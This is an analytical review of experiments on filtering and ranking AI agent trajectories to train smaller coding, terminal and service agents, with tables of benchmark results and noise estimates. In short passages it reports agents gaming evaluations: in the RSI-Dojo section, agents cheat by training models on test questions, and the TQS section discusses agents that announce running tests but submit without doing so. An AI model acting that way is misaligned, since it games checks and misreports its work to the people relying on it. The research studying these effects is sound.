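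Dockerless reads the issue, the agent's patch and a reference patch, and writes two to four questions, such as where the fix should take effect. Other copies of the model search the repository for answers. Dockerless then outputs 1 if it judges the patch correct and 0 if not. The patch's score is the probability of 1 relative to 0. Zeng, Shi and colleagues averaged two such scores for each patch and kept the 4,000 runs with the highest averages. They also trained students on 4,000 random runs, on all 16,000, and on 4,000 runs that agents had made in properly configured environments.

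| Training set | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-bench Multilingual | SWE-bench Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (Qwen3.5-9B) | 59.6 | 41.3 | 32.3 |
| All 16,000 runs | 58.8 | 41.3 | 31.9 |
| Random 4,000 | 58.2 | 44.3 | 32.0 |
| Selected 4,000 | 60.6 | 47.7 | 35.3 |
| 4,000 from configured environments | 60.0 | 48.3 | 33.9 |

Training on all the runs did not beat the untrained model on any of the three benchmarks. Training on the selected runs beat training on the same number of random runs by 2.4, 3.4 and 3.3 points. The gap is 12 of 500 issues on SWE-bench Verified and about 10 tasks on SWE-bench Multilingual, which *From SWE-ZERO to SWE-HERO* (2026) describes as a 300-task benchmark of generalization across programming languages. Each gap is small enough to be chance, but the selected runs did better on all three benchmarks.

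Training on 4,000 random runs worked about as well as training on all 16,000, so the amount of data made little difference here. The filter also helped, although it was far from perfect. When Dockerless scores one correct and one incorrect patch from a balanced test set, it scores the correct one higher about 81% of the time for SWE-bench Verified issues and 72% for a second benchmark that covers several languages.

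The bare system may have made the failed runs unusually bad. An agent that can't install a library may spend many steps on a problem the student will never face in a normal test environment. The filter could be removing some of those runs, and if so, it would help less with ordinary data.

*Terminal-Universe* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested the filter on ordinary terminal tasks with a stronger teacher. The teacher, Qwen3.7-Max, attempted tasks that involved one software project and harder tasks that required adapting a feature from a second project. A language model wrote the tests. The student, Qwen3.5-27B, scored 46.2% on Terminal-Bench 2.1 before training.

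| Tasks | Filter | Number of runs | Score on Terminal-Bench 2.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One project | none | 35,100 | 56.0 ± 3.3 |
| One project | passing only | 25,400 | 56.4 ± 2.6 |
| Two projects | none | 7,100 | 53.2 ± 2.1 |
| Two projects | passing only | 3,500 | 55.4 ± 2.7 |

On the easier tasks, the filter cut training by more than a quarter without changing the score. On the harder tasks, the student scored 2.2 points higher with half the data. Wu, Zhang and colleagues conclude that filtering matters more when tasks are harder. That is plausible, because the teacher failed about half of the harder tasks but only 28% of the easier ones. However, the 2.2-point gain is no larger than the variation between repeated test runs.

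These comparisons probably understate the filter's benefit, because the filtered sets are smaller. In another experiment, the same student scored 53.2 after training on 17,600 unfiltered one-project runs and 56.0 after training on 35,100. If the score rises by the same amount with each doubling of the data, training on 25,400 unfiltered runs would give about 54.7. The filtered set of that size gave 56.4, so the filter might add about 1.7 points at equal size.

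The choice of teacher had a far larger effect. Wu, Zhang and colleagues began with 35,800 public runs by various agents. Training on those runs lowered the student's average score across two agent programs from 47.0 to 36.7. They then rebuilt the projects and had Qwen3.7-Max attempt the same tasks again. Training on the new runs instead, still without a filter, gave a score of 52.1, about 15 points higher than training on the public runs. That difference is several times the effect of any outcome filter in these experiments on the same student.

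They also kept some failures. In part of their data, a simulated user keeps making new requests over a long session. They kept a session if the agent passed at least two rounds, and cut off only a final string of failures. In 69.6% of the 3,079 sessions, the agent fails a round and later repairs the problem. EvoCode-Bench v2 gives a model successive coding requests and measures the share it completes in order. Adding these sessions to the training data raised the student's score from 18.4% to 21.0%. When the researchers generated the sessions without testing each round, the score was 18.8%. A filter based on eventual success can thus keep many examples of recovery. However, the gain is not due to filtering alone, because the tests also guided the simulated user's requests.

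### Outcome and behaviour filters compared directly

*Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (Gao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) compares an outcome filter with a behaviour filter on the same kind of runs. The agents' task is to improve a small language model by choosing data, training the model and testing it.

The outcome filter kept a run if the small model measurably improved. The behaviour filter removed runs in which the agent showed certain bad habits, such as repeatedly changing the training settings without looking at any of the model's wrong answers, or training on too little data while neglecting the token that marks where a model should stop writing. It also removed runs in which the agent failed to submit a final model in the required format. After both filters, 324 runs remained, which the researchers split into 1,240 training examples.

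They then tested students on PostTrainBench-Lite, which pairs each of three small models with four target benchmarks, for 12 settings in total. A score of 0 means the agent's model is no better than the original, and 100 means it matches the version that the model's own developer trained to follow instructions. The student, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, scored 5.8 before training.

| Target benchmark | Behaviour filter only | Outcome filter only | Both |
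|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 0.0 | 4.1 | 0.0 |
| BFCL (tool calls) | 46.2 | 32.6 | 95.1 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 47.5 | 39.9 | 69.5 |
| HumanEval (short programs) | 28.9 | 27.9 | 48.6 |
| **Average** | **30.66** | **26.13** | **53.29** |

Adding the outcome filter to the behaviour filter raised the average by 22.6 points, and adding the behaviour filter to the outcome filter raised it by 27.2. This is the best direct evidence that each filter catches something the other misses. The student trained with the outcome filter alone failed to complete any training run in 2 of the 12 settings, while the other two students completed at least one in every setting.

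A larger training set probably does not explain why the student trained with both filters did best. Gao and colleagues do not give the sizes of the two single-filter sets, but if they applied the filters to the same pool and kept every run that passed, each of those sets must be at least as large as the set with both filters.

The size of the gain is much less certain than its direction. Raising one setting's score from 0 to 100 adds 8.3 points to the average, so three such changes would add more than the whole 22.6-point gain. More than half of the gain comes from the three BFCL settings. The behaviour filter is also partly an outcome filter, since an agent that doesn't submit a model can't succeed. The experiment didn't include a student trained with neither filter, so it can't show whether an outcome filter alone is better than no filter.

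Cheating may also confound the comparison. The researchers removed runs in which they detected cheating, but they don't say whether they did so for every student in the comparison. An agent that trains its model on the test questions will often show an improvement, so the outcome filter alone would keep its run. A student that learned to do this would score 0 wherever the benchmark's judges caught it. If the outcome-only set contained such runs, some of the behaviour filter's apparent benefit would come from removing them.

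The outcome filter also removed most of the hard mathematics tasks, because the teachers rarely managed to improve a model on them. Gao and colleagues blame this for their student's weak results on AIME 2025. But the student trained with only the behaviour filter, which didn't require success, also scored 0 there, so keeping failed attempts apparently didn't teach it how to succeed. For tasks that the teacher can't do, using a better teacher may help more than loosening the filter.

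### Why the results conflict

The table orders the terminal and coding experiments by the student's score before training. The effect is the score with the filter minus the score without it, for the training sets closest in size.

| Experiment | Student's score before training | Share of runs kept | Effect of the filter, in points | Equal set sizes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheng and colleagues, 8B | 2.2% | 40% | −2.3 | yes |
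| Nemotron-Terminal, 8B | 2.5% | 32% | −7.3 | no |
| Cheng and colleagues, 14B | 4.5% | 40% | −2.3 | yes |
| Wu, Zhang and colleagues, one project | 46.2% | 72% | +0.4 | no |
| Wu, Zhang and colleagues, two projects | 46.2% | 49% | +2.2 | no |
| Zeng, Shi and colleagues, SWE-bench Verified | 59.6% | 25% | +2.4 | yes |

**The student's starting level** fits this pattern best. A model that solves 2% of terminal tasks has to learn how to issue commands, read their output and keep going, and a failed run by a good teacher shows all of that. A model that already solves half of them learns little from another ordinary command, and a wrong approach can hurt it more. The damage from the public runs that Wu, Zhang and colleagues collected also fits this explanation. A run's value may depend on whether it is better than what the student would do by itself.

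Six comparisons from four projects can't establish this, particularly since the weak students are all older models that learned from the same teacher. RSI-Dojo is also an exception, since its student started at 5.8 and the outcome filter helped a great deal once the behaviour filter was in place. This may be partly because a single neglected setting can ruin a whole training run, so failed runs in that kind of work contain less worth copying.

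Data size explains part of the Nemotron-Terminal result, but it doesn't fully explain why the experiments disagree. Filtering still did slightly worse in the size-matched experiment by Cheng and colleagues, and four times as much data did not help the student model in the experiment by Zeng, Shi and colleagues.

Task difficulty probably explains more. An outcome filter removes hard tasks and the long runs that come with them. In *Beyond Resolution Rates* (2026), every coding agent's failed runs were longer than its successful ones, by between 14% and 112%. On the 416 tasks that some agents solved and others didn't, failed runs were only 10% longer than successful runs on the same task, so much of the difference in length comes from the tasks. A student trained only on passing runs therefore sees fewer long runs, even if it could learn nothing from the failed runs themselves.

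The number of tasks the filter removes depends on how many times the teacher attempts each one. With one attempt per task and a 40% pass rate, the filter removes 60% of the tasks. If every task had the same 40% chance on each attempt, ten attempts would leave only 0.6% of tasks without a passing run. Pass rates on real tasks vary widely, and a teacher may never pass some tasks, but extra attempts still recover many of those it passes only some of the time.

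Losing tasks also seems to hurt performance more than losing runs. When Wu, Zhang and colleagues doubled their data with new projects, the student's score rose by 2.8 points, compared with 0.7 when they doubled it with second solutions to the same tasks.

Developers can also help the teacher pass the filter more often. Cheng and colleagues gave their teacher step-by-step guidelines while it worked, which raised its success rate on a sample of 500 tasks from 27.6% to 39.6%. They removed the guidelines from the text before training the student. In Gao and colleagues' work, giving the agents extra guidance raised the share of runs that passed the filter from 42% to 56%.

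It is less clear which set of tasks was harder. Cheng and colleagues report that DeepSeek-V3.2 passes 79.8% of the Nemotron-Terminal tasks, twice its rate on their own tasks, and conclude that theirs are much harder. But 79.8% is also the share of completed Nemotron-Terminal runs that passed (83,448 of 104,603). If their figure leaves out unfinished runs, the true rate is about 32%, and the Nemotron-Terminal tasks are the harder ones. The filter would then have removed even more of the difficult work in the Nemotron-Terminal experiment, which fits the larger loss.

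Filtering out failed runs hurt when the teacher was DeepSeek-V3.2 (38% on Terminal-Bench 2.0) and was neutral or helpful when it was Qwen3.7-Max (70%). Judging by teacher strength alone, filtering should have helped more with DeepSeek-V3.2, because a weaker teacher's failed runs should contain more bad steps. The gap between teacher and student may matter more, because even a mediocre teacher is far ahead of a student that scores 2%.

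Poor tests could explain why a filter fails to help, but they don't easily explain why it does harm. If tests rejected good runs at random, the passing runs would be about as good as any other sample of the same size. For the filter to do harm, the tests would have to reject particular kinds of good runs, such as unusual solutions or long tasks with many requirements. This may well happen with tests like those in the Nemotron-Terminal data, which a language model wrote without a known correct solution.

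### What a cleaner experiment would vary

None of these groups changed the share of failed runs in steps while keeping everything else the same. A researcher could do that by taking tasks on which the same teacher has both passed and failed, and training several students on one run per task. One student would get only passing runs, another a quarter failed runs, another half, and so on. The tasks, the teacher and the number of runs would be the same, so any difference between the students would come from the failed runs. The test set would need to be much larger than 89 tasks to detect effects of two or three points.

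Even this design would leave out the tasks that the teacher never passes, for which failed runs are the only examples available. Such tasks can be common, as they were in Lan and colleagues' simulated store. A second comparison could add failed runs on these tasks to one student's data, and the same number of extra passing runs on easier tasks to another's.

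## Training experiments that rank passing runs with rules

When more runs pass than a developer wants to train on, the developer can rank them by process and keep the best. Li and colleagues tested whether this helps, using their rule-based Trajectory Quality Score (TQS). Every run they trained on had passed the outcome filter, so any difference between their student models must come from something the filter does not measure.

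### The TQS experiment

The student was Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B-Instruct, and the teacher was Qwen3-Coder-480B, from the same family. Li and colleagues started with the 38,382 passing runs that fit within 32,768 tokens and chose three sets of 1,024: the runs with the highest TQS, the runs with the lowest, and a random sample. All three sets drew on the same three source collections in the same proportions.

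| | Top | Random | Bottom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average TQS | 0.714 | 0.589 | 0.454 |
| Average steps | 34.2 | 41.0 | 53.0 |
| Average tokens | 28,100 | 26,900 | 26,300 |
| Different tasks | 847 | 825 | 847 |
| Most runs from one task | 30 | 59 | 30 |

They trained a fresh copy of the student on each set with identical settings, using LoRA, which trains a small number of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. They also trained students on four control sets of the same size and tested all the models on SWE-bench Verified. The last three columns of the next table show their percentages converted into whole tasks.

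| Training set | Resolve rate | Easy (of 194) | Medium (of 261) | Hard (of 45) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained student) | 24.4% | 71 | 50 | 1 |
| Random | 24.8% | 79 | 44 | 1 |
| Lowest TQS | 21.8% | 65 | 44 | 0 |
| Shortest, by tokens | 24.2% | 73 | 48 | 0 |
| Best on fault flags only | 25.2% | 73 | 52 | 1 |
| High TQS, lengths matched to random | 27.0% | 79 | 54 | 2 |
| Highest TQS | 27.6% | 82 | 53 | 3 |
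| Highest rated by GPT-4o | 28.4% | 84 | 55 | 3 |

The untrained model solved 122 tasks. Training on random passing runs added only two, and training on the top set added 16. Training on the bottom set lowered the total by 13, even though every run in that set had passed its tests. If that loss is real, training only on runs that pass an outcome filter can make a model worse.

Li and colleagues suggest that ranking helps more on harder tasks, because the student trained on top-ranked runs beat the one trained on random runs by 1.6 points on easy tasks and 4.5 on hard ones. But on the hard tasks, the first student solved only three and the second solved one. The medium tasks are slightly better evidence, with 53 solved against 44, although part of that gap is there because the student trained on random runs did worse than the untrained model.

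The tiny gain from random runs is not typical of this student model. In *Yet Even Less Is Even Better For Agentic, Reasoning, and Coding LLMs*, the CodeArts Model Team (2026) raised the same model from 26.6% to 34.4% with ordinary rejection sampling, and to 43.4% with a method that uses a learned score, uses a model judge and extracts good segments. Because the method combines all three, the learned score's own contribution is unknown.

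### Screening out flagged faults

The fault-flag set is the closest of these controls to a simple process filter. Li and colleagues ranked runs by the Dirty Pattern Indicator alone, the TQS component that penalizes loops, repeated errors and two other faults. The student trained on this set solved 126 tasks, two more than the random student and 12 fewer than the student trained on the top set.

This small gain is unsurprising because only 13.6% of the random set had a flagged fault, so removing all the flagged runs would replace about 140 of the 1,024. Most of the remaining runs tie for the best possible score, so choosing among them by this indicator is close to choosing at random. Such a filter is likely to help little when the teacher rarely loops.

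A pool with more faults might benefit more. The bottom set had far more flagged faults and produced the worst student. But its runs also scored badly on the other measures, so the result doesn't show how much of the harm came from loops and repeated errors.

### Length as a rival explanation

A process score can look useful simply because it selects short runs. The student trained on the shortest runs solved 121 tasks, three fewer than the student trained on randomly chosen runs, so choosing short runs is not enough.

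However, Li and colleagues defined "shortest" by tokens, and the top set has slightly more tokens per run than the random set. It also has fewer steps per run and averages about 820 tokens per step, compared with about 660 in the random set and 500 in the bottom set. The control rules out a benefit from short logs, but not one from runs with fewer, longer steps. Training on a set chosen for the fewest steps would test that.

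The length-matched set has a similar limitation. The student trained on it kept most of the gain, at 27.0%. But if the runs were matched by token count, their lengths were already close, and the difference in steps may have remained.

Li and colleagues also checked runs of 25 to 40 steps and found that TQS still separated the top set from the bottom set perfectly. This must be true for runs of any length, because the lowest score in the top set (0.706) is above the highest in the bottom set (0.470).

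A process check is supposed to remove wasted steps, so a lower step count isn't a problem in itself. But runs with few steps may come from easier tasks, in which case the student might have improved because the mix of tasks changed. Comparing students trained on different runs of the *same* tasks would settle this.

Other experiments show that either longer or shorter runs can be better for training. In *OpenThoughts-Agent*, Raoof, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on sets of 10,000 runs chosen by simple rules. The best rule kept only runs with at least five turns.

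| Rule | SWE-bench Verified (100 tasks) | OpenThoughts-TBLite | Terminal-Bench 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least five turns | 29.0 | 19.1 | 11.6 |
| No timeouts | 26.7 | 18.0 | 10.5 |
| No runs by subagents | 23.0 | 17.3 | 10.9 |

Longer runs kept their advantage when the researchers equalized the number of training tokens. Their pipeline did not filter runs by outcome, so the agent may have given up in some of the very short ones. A minimum length could be useful even among passing runs, because the quick, unverified repairs that Sahoo and colleagues found averaged only 3.2 steps.

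The opposite rule helped in *Teaching Thinking Models to Reason with Tools* (2026), where dropping teacher runs longer than 16,000 tokens raised a student's accuracy on HMMT25 contest problems from 78.3% to 82.5% but hardly changed its score on another mathematics benchmark. Neither result supports using length as a general measure of quality, since very short runs can lack the work a student should learn and very long ones can teach it to ramble.

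The TQS experiment provides no evidence about long coding runs. It excluded runs over 32,768 tokens, which left 24.7% of the passing runs overall and only 17.5% of those from SWE-rebench, one of the three sources. The excluded runs are the most likely to contain a slow recovery from a serious mistake, and the case for keeping untidy runs is strongest when they contain one.

### How much of the gain could be chance

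The top student beat the random student by 2.8 points, or 14 tasks out of 500. If a student solves a share *p* of *n* tasks, the standard error of that share is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). For the two students this gives

√(0.276 × 0.724 / 500) ≈ 0.020

√(0.248 × 0.752 / 500) ≈ 0.019

and for the difference between them

√(0.020² + 0.019²) ≈ 0.028

The gap is about as large as its standard error. This estimate is somewhat pessimistic, because both students attempted the same tasks and probably solved many of the same ones. If the top student solved 45 tasks that the random student missed, and missed 31 that the random student solved, the standard error would be about 1.7 points. The gap would then be 1.6 times its standard error, still below the usual threshold of about two for statistical significance.

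Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, tested agents ten times each on these 500 tasks without changing anything. Each agent's highest and lowest scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points, and the median standard deviation was 1.5 points. The difference between two single tests would have a standard deviation of 1.5 × √2 ≈ 2.1 points, so two identical students would differ by at least 2.8 points about one time in five.

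Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that reliably detecting a 2-point improvement takes about nine tests of each agent. By the same formula, a 2.8-point improvement takes about five. Li and colleagues trained each student only once, so more tests would still not show how much results vary between training runs. The same data can produce somewhat different students when the order of examples or other random choices change.

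The overall pattern is more convincing than the single gap. The top student beat the bottom student by 5.8 points, about twice the standard error calculated by the first method, and the random student scored between them. The length-matched student, trained separately, also beat the random one, though its training set probably shares many runs with the top set. TQS therefore probably selects somewhat better training runs, but the benefit could range from well under 2.8 points to about twice that.

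It may also depend on the student and the teacher. In preliminary experiments with a 7-billion-parameter student, Li and colleagues found no stable differences between ways of selecting runs. All their runs came from one teacher in one agent program, and TQS may need new thresholds for other teachers or programs.

### Does intent mismatch matter most?

Li and colleagues then removed one group of measures from TQS at a time, chose a new top set using the remaining measures, and trained a new student on that set.

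| Score used to choose the runs | Resolve rate | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| Full TQS | 27.6% | 138 |
| Without reactions to errors, timing of the first edit and variety of tool use | 25.8% | 129 |
| Without the focus of observations and files | 24.6% | 123 |
| Without intent-action consistency | 23.0% | 115 |

Without the intent-action consistency rule, the student solved 23 fewer tasks and did worse than the untrained model. Li and colleagues conclude that it is especially important to choose runs whose actions follow from their stated reasoning.

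The result in the row above makes it hard to accept that intent-action consistency is the main source of the benefit. Removing the focus measures raised its share of the remaining weight to 42% (0.25 out of 0.60). If it were the main source, ranking by the remaining measures should have produced a good student, but that student solved one task fewer than the one trained on random runs.

It is also odd that removing a useful measure would make a selection worse than random. That should happen only if the remaining measures favour bad runs, which is possible here. Without intent-action consistency, the measure of how focused the observations are has 40% of the weight, and an unproductive loop can raise that score. Intent-action consistency might have been keeping such runs out of the selection.

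Chance is a simpler explanation for at least part of the drop. A fall of 4.6 points is about 2.2 times the standard deviation expected between two tests of identical student models, and that standard deviation leaves out variation between training runs. This is also the largest of three drops, and the largest of several noisy results tends to overstate the real effect. Training each version five or more times would show whether the order of the three rows is stable.

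Even if the effect is real, it may have little to do with whether agents do what they say, because many of the mismatches the measure finds are probably false alarms. High-scoring runs may instead be those in which the teacher states its next action plainly, or reads files with the reading tool rather than the shell. Both habits could make a run easier to imitate.

To test more directly whether student models copy intent mismatch, a researcher could take runs in which the agent says it will run the tests and does so, make copies in which it says the same thing but submits without running them, and train separate students on each version. The researcher could then count how often the students skip a test they announced, and report this separately from the resolve rate.

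### What the trained students did

Li and colleagues also computed TQS components from the students' own attempts at SWE-bench Verified. Higher is better for every measure in this table except steps.

| Behaviour on the benchmark | Top student | Random student | Bottom student |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average steps | 50.7 | 57.6 | 63.5 |
| Focus of observations | 0.571 | 0.521 | 0.484 |
| Freedom from flagged faults | 0.931 | 0.923 | 0.906 |
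| Narrowing of files | 0.570 | 0.548 | 0.568 |
| Timing of the first edit | 0.777 | 0.798 | 0.772 |
| Change of approach after an error | 0.192 | 0.267 | 0.164 |

The students' step counts rank in the same order as their training sets', which suggests that the students partly learned from the runs how many steps to take. Failed attempts tend to be longer, so solving more tasks would also lower the average, but that can't explain much of the difference. The top student solved 5.8% more of the tasks than the bottom student and took 12.8 fewer steps on average, so each extra success would have to save about 220 steps to account for the gap.

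Flagged faults were much less sensitive to the training data. The share of training runs with a flagged fault was 64.3% in the bottom set and 1.0% in the top set, but the students' average penalty fell only from 0.094 to 0.069, about a quarter. Most of the faults in the top student's attempts must therefore come from something else, such as habits from earlier training or confusion on tasks it couldn't solve.

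The students' response to errors is the most disappointing result. The top training set averaged 0.826 for changing approach after an error, but the student trained on it scored 0.192, lower than the random student. After an error, it mostly repeated the same kind of action on the same files, even though its training data contained many examples of the teacher doing otherwise.

One possible reason is that the student makes errors the teacher never made, so the teacher's recoveries don't fit. That would match the argument that students need practice in the situations they create themselves. But the measure is crude and gives some sensible responses a 0. Li and colleagues also don't report the untrained model's scores in this comparison, so it can't show whether training reduced looping overall. Nor do they report any student's intent-action consistency, which leaves open whether choosing consistent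 runs made the student more consistent.

### Sixteen experiments measured by loss

Han (2026), in *A Systematic Evaluation of Trajectory Data Curation for LoRA Fine-Tuning*, studied a wider range of selection rules with a smaller student model, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct. Han started with 67,074 coding runs, of which 32,161 had passed, and scored the passing runs on two equally weighted qualities.

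- **Efficiency** combines how often the agent followed an error with a similar action and how many steps it took compared with the median for the same task.
- **Style** combines the variety of the agent's actions with how often it used file names and error types from earlier observations.

Models of this size solve about 1% of SWE-bench Verified, and Han estimates that detecting a one-point improvement would take more than 3,000 tasks per student. The study therefore measures each student's loss on held-out runs. A lower loss means the student predicts the teacher better, but doesn't show that it can finish a task.

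Han checked the substitute by having four models write the opening of a run for 100 issues. The lower a model's loss, the closer its openings were to the teacher's. Four models are too few to establish much, and the comparison again scores models by their resemblance to the teacher. A more serious problem is that none of the 16 fine-tuned students reliably produced tool calls in the required format, so they could not have worked as agents without extra help.

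Doubling a random training set from 500 to 1,000 runs lowered the loss by 12.6%. At 500 runs, training on the best-scoring runs gave a loss only 0.7% lower than training on a random set. At 2,000 runs, the gap was 3.6%, which was statistically significant. Han concludes that quantity matters more than quality at this scale but that ranking may become more useful as the training set grows.

The test set is a problem because Han's main results use 200 runs from the top tenth by the same score that selected the training runs. The study also reports the loss on random runs and on runs from the bottom tenth.

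| Training set | Loss on high-scoring runs | Loss on random runs | Loss on low-scoring runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 random, passing or failing | 0.4737 | 0.4875 | 0.5232 |
| 500 random passing | 0.4786 | 0.4886 | 0.5212 |
| 500 highest-scoring passing | 0.4704 | 0.4878 | 0.5260 |
| 500 lowest-scoring passing | 0.4869 | 0.4916 | 0.5185 |
| 2,000 random, passing or failing | 0.3871 | 0.3939 | 0.4190 |
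| 2,000 highest-scoring passing | 0.3732 | 0.3943 | 0.4269 |

With 2,000 runs, ranking gave no advantage on random test runs and raised the loss on low-scoring ones by 1.9%. Of the students trained on 500 runs, the one given the lowest-scoring runs best predicted low-scoring test runs. Each student became better at predicting the kind of run it had trained on. This is good evidence that students pick up the style of their training runs, but no evidence that students with the high-scoring style solve more tasks.

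The random sets also include failed runs, so comparing them with the top sets measures the combined effect of filtering by outcome and ranking. The 500 random *passing* runs are a better baseline for the ranking alone. Compared with training on those, training on the top set lowered the loss on high-scoring runs by 1.7%, which was not statistically significant.

Han also found that ranking only by repeated errors, which are easy to count, worked about as well as ranking by the full score, with losses of 0.4714 and 0.4704 respectively. But at 500 runs the full score was barely distinguishable from random selection, and none of the simplified scores differed significantly from it, so the result doesn't show which fault matters most.

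### Recovery, efficiency and variety together

*TopoCurate* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gave runs credit for recovering from problems, whereas penalizing repeated errors treats recovery mainly as the absence of a fault. The agents handled customer-service requests for airlines, retail and telecoms in τ²-bench. The teacher was Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the main student for the ablation was Qwen3-8B.

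TopoCurate needs several runs of each task. It merges them into one graph by treating two turns as the same state if their tool calls and results are similar. So the same call can lead to different states: changing an order leads to one state if the change succeeds and to another if the system asks for the customer's confirmation. TopoCurate estimates the chance of success from each state using the share of runs that reached it and succeeded. It then gives every passing run three scores.

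**Recovery** rewards a run whose chance of success falls and then rises. Suppose a telecom agent gets a connection error, after which only 20% of attempts succeed. It restarts the device, and three turns later it reaches a state from which 80% succeed. This adds (0.8 − 0.2)/3 = 0.2 to the run's score, and a faster recovery would add more.

**Efficiency** compares the agent's route between two states with the shortest route in the graph. If the agent took eight turns where four would do, that stretch scores 0.5, and the run gets the score of its worst stretch. This penalizes loops and redundant calls without a separate rule for each.

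**Diversity** gives more credit to runs that pass through rarely visited states with a good chance of success.

After the outcome filter, Yang and colleagues ranked the runs by a weighted sum of these scores and kept about 2,400 of roughly 3,000. They then removed one score at a time. The table gives the average success rate over the three kinds of service.

| Selection | Average success rate |
|---|---|
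| Outcome filter only | 45.1% |
| All three scores | 47.0% |
| Without recovery | 45.6% |
| Without efficiency | 43.5% |
| Without diversity | 43.1% |

Ranking runs by recovery and diversity but not efficiency produced a worse student than not ranking them at all. This suggests that recoveries are worth keeping when the rest of the run is efficient, but that favouring runs with recoveries regardless of efficiency can make the student worse. Ranking by recovery and efficiency but not diversity did slightly worse still, perhaps because the selected runs were too similar. Li and colleagues dropped a candidate measure from TQS because it, too, made the selected runs too similar.

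Yang and colleagues describe recovery as essential, but removing it lowered performance less than removing efficiency or diversity. The effects may also be too small to rank. The default weights were 0.4 for efficiency, 0.3 for diversity and 0.3 for recovery. Changing them to 0.3, 0.4 and 0.4 lowered the average from 47.0% to 45.2%, almost erasing the gain over the outcome filter. Yang and colleagues call the method robust to its weights, but it seems more likely that the gain is fragile or partly noise. They tested each student eight times per task, which reduces the noise from testing but not the variation between training runs.

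Their size-matched comparisons are stronger evidence for ranking. Here the selection was much stricter, and both students trained on the same amount of data.

| Share of runs kept | Outcome filter only | TopoCurate | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 31.2% | 38.9% | 7.7 points |
| 10% | 36.8% | 42.1% | 5.3 points |
| 20% | 40.5% | 44.8% | 4.3 points |

Training on a fifth of the runs, chosen by TopoCurate, worked about as well as training on the whole outcome-filtered set. The advantage shrinks as the developer keeps more runs, partly because the two training sets inevitably overlap more. Some of the advantage may come from the choice of tasks, since TopoCurate ranks runs across the whole pool and could favour tasks that offer more to learn. Ranking runs within each task would separate the effect of choosing better tasks from the effect of choosing better runs.

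The trained students' behaviour changed as intended. On telecom tasks, Yang and colleagues' measure of recovery rose from about 0.15 to 0.28, and across the three services the students needed roughly 0.5 to 2 fewer turns per success. The top TQS student did not respond better to errors. The difference may arise because TQS rewards doing something different after an error, whether or not it helps, while TopoCurate rewards the agent only for getting back to a state from which attempts usually succeed.

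## Training experiments that rank passing runs with a model judge or a reference solution

A language model can try to judge whether an agent's claim follows from what it has read and whether a search was worth making, neither of which the rules tested so far can check. Knowing the correct solution may help. Two groups have trained student models on the examples that a model judge scored highest. A third group used developers' own fixes to build better runs.

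### ClawTrack's filtering experiment

Wu and colleagues had strong models, including Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and GLM-5.2, attempt tasks from three existing benchmarks, which produced 20,415 runs. Their judge, Claude Opus 4.8, scored every turn with the formula described earlier. About 7,200 runs had a correct result and an average process score of at least 0.65, and the researchers trained three Qwen3 models of different sizes on the 5,000 with the highest scores. For comparison, they separately trained the same three models on 5,000 random runs with correct results, using the same settings.

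Each student attempted 229 ClawTrack tasks three times. Pass@3 counts the tasks a model passes at least once in three attempts, and Pass³ counts those it passes all three times. A model with a 50% chance of passing each attempt would pass a task at least once 87.5% of the time and all three times 12.5% of the time.

| Student | Training set | Pass@3 | Pass³ | Average task score | Average process score |
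|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14B | none | 26 | 6 | 0.285 | 0.202 |
| 14B | random | 34 | 8 | 0.326 | 0.247 |
| 14B | top-ranked | 44 | 12 | 0.410 | 0.372 |
| 30B | none | 44 | 13 | 0.439 | 0.311 |
| 30B | random | 57 | 16 | 0.479 | 0.363 |
| 30B | top-ranked | 73 | 21 | 0.569 | 0.517 |
| 80B | none | 52 | 17 | 0.505 | 0.348 |
| 80B | random | 67 | 22 | 0.551 | 0.407 |
| 80B | top-ranked | 86 | 30 | 0.637 | 0.569 |

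The paper gives no unit for the pass figures, but they are almost certainly numbers of tasks out of 229. The largest student's 86 would then be 37.6%, close to the 37.1% of Gemini 2.5 Pro, a model with nearly the same average task score. If 86 were a percentage, the student would be well above Claude Opus 4.7, one of its teachers, which scores 76.4%.

With ranking, the three students therefore solved 10, 16 and 19 more tasks, gains of 4.4, 7.0 and 8.3 percentage points. Calculated as for the TQS students, these gains are 1.2 to 1.9 times their standard errors, so no single gain is convincing. All three students did better with ranking, but they learned from the same two sets, so a random sample that happened to be poor would have inflated all three gains.

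### Selecting and marking with the same judge

The pass counts are also partly circular. An attempt passes only if its task score and its process score each reach a minimum. The process score comes from Claude Opus 4.8, which also chose the training runs using the same four criteria. A student could therefore pass more tasks just by learning to work in a way that this judge rates highly.

The task score alone avoids that condition, and it rose too. Training on the top-ranked set raised it from 0.326 to 0.410 for the smallest student, from 0.479 to 0.569 for the middle one and from 0.551 to 0.637 for the largest. Each student gained about twice as much as it did from training on random runs. This is the best evidence in the experiment that ranking produced more capable students, but it isn't fully independent of a judge's preferences, because a language model also assesses part of each task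 score.

In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) measured how much a judge favours students of a related teacher. They trained copies of the same small model on answers by GPT-4o or Gemini 1.5, then had both teachers judge which student answered better. If GPT-4o prefers its own student in 60% of comparisons and Gemini prefers that same student in 40%, the average is 50%, and GPT-4o's figure is 20% above it. The leakage score averages this excess over the two judges.

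The score was 23.6% when the judge and teacher were the same model, 8.9% for different models from the same series, and 2.8% for different series from the same company. The effect isn't universal, since the score for GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 was close to zero. Much of the effect seems to come from how the answers are written. In a later test with a different judge, rewriting the answers to remove their style cut one pair's score from 17.5% to 9.0%.

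ClawTrack is closest to the same-series case, because Opus 4.8 judged runs by Opus 4.7. Both training sets drew on the same teachers, so this kind of leakage would distort the comparison only if the judge selected more Opus 4.7 runs than a random draw would. That seems likely, because Opus 4.7 has a higher average process score on ClawTrack (0.660) than GPT-5.5 (0.637) or GLM-5.2 (0.621). Opus 4.7 also has the highest task score, so the students may have improved partly because they trained on more runs from the best teacher.

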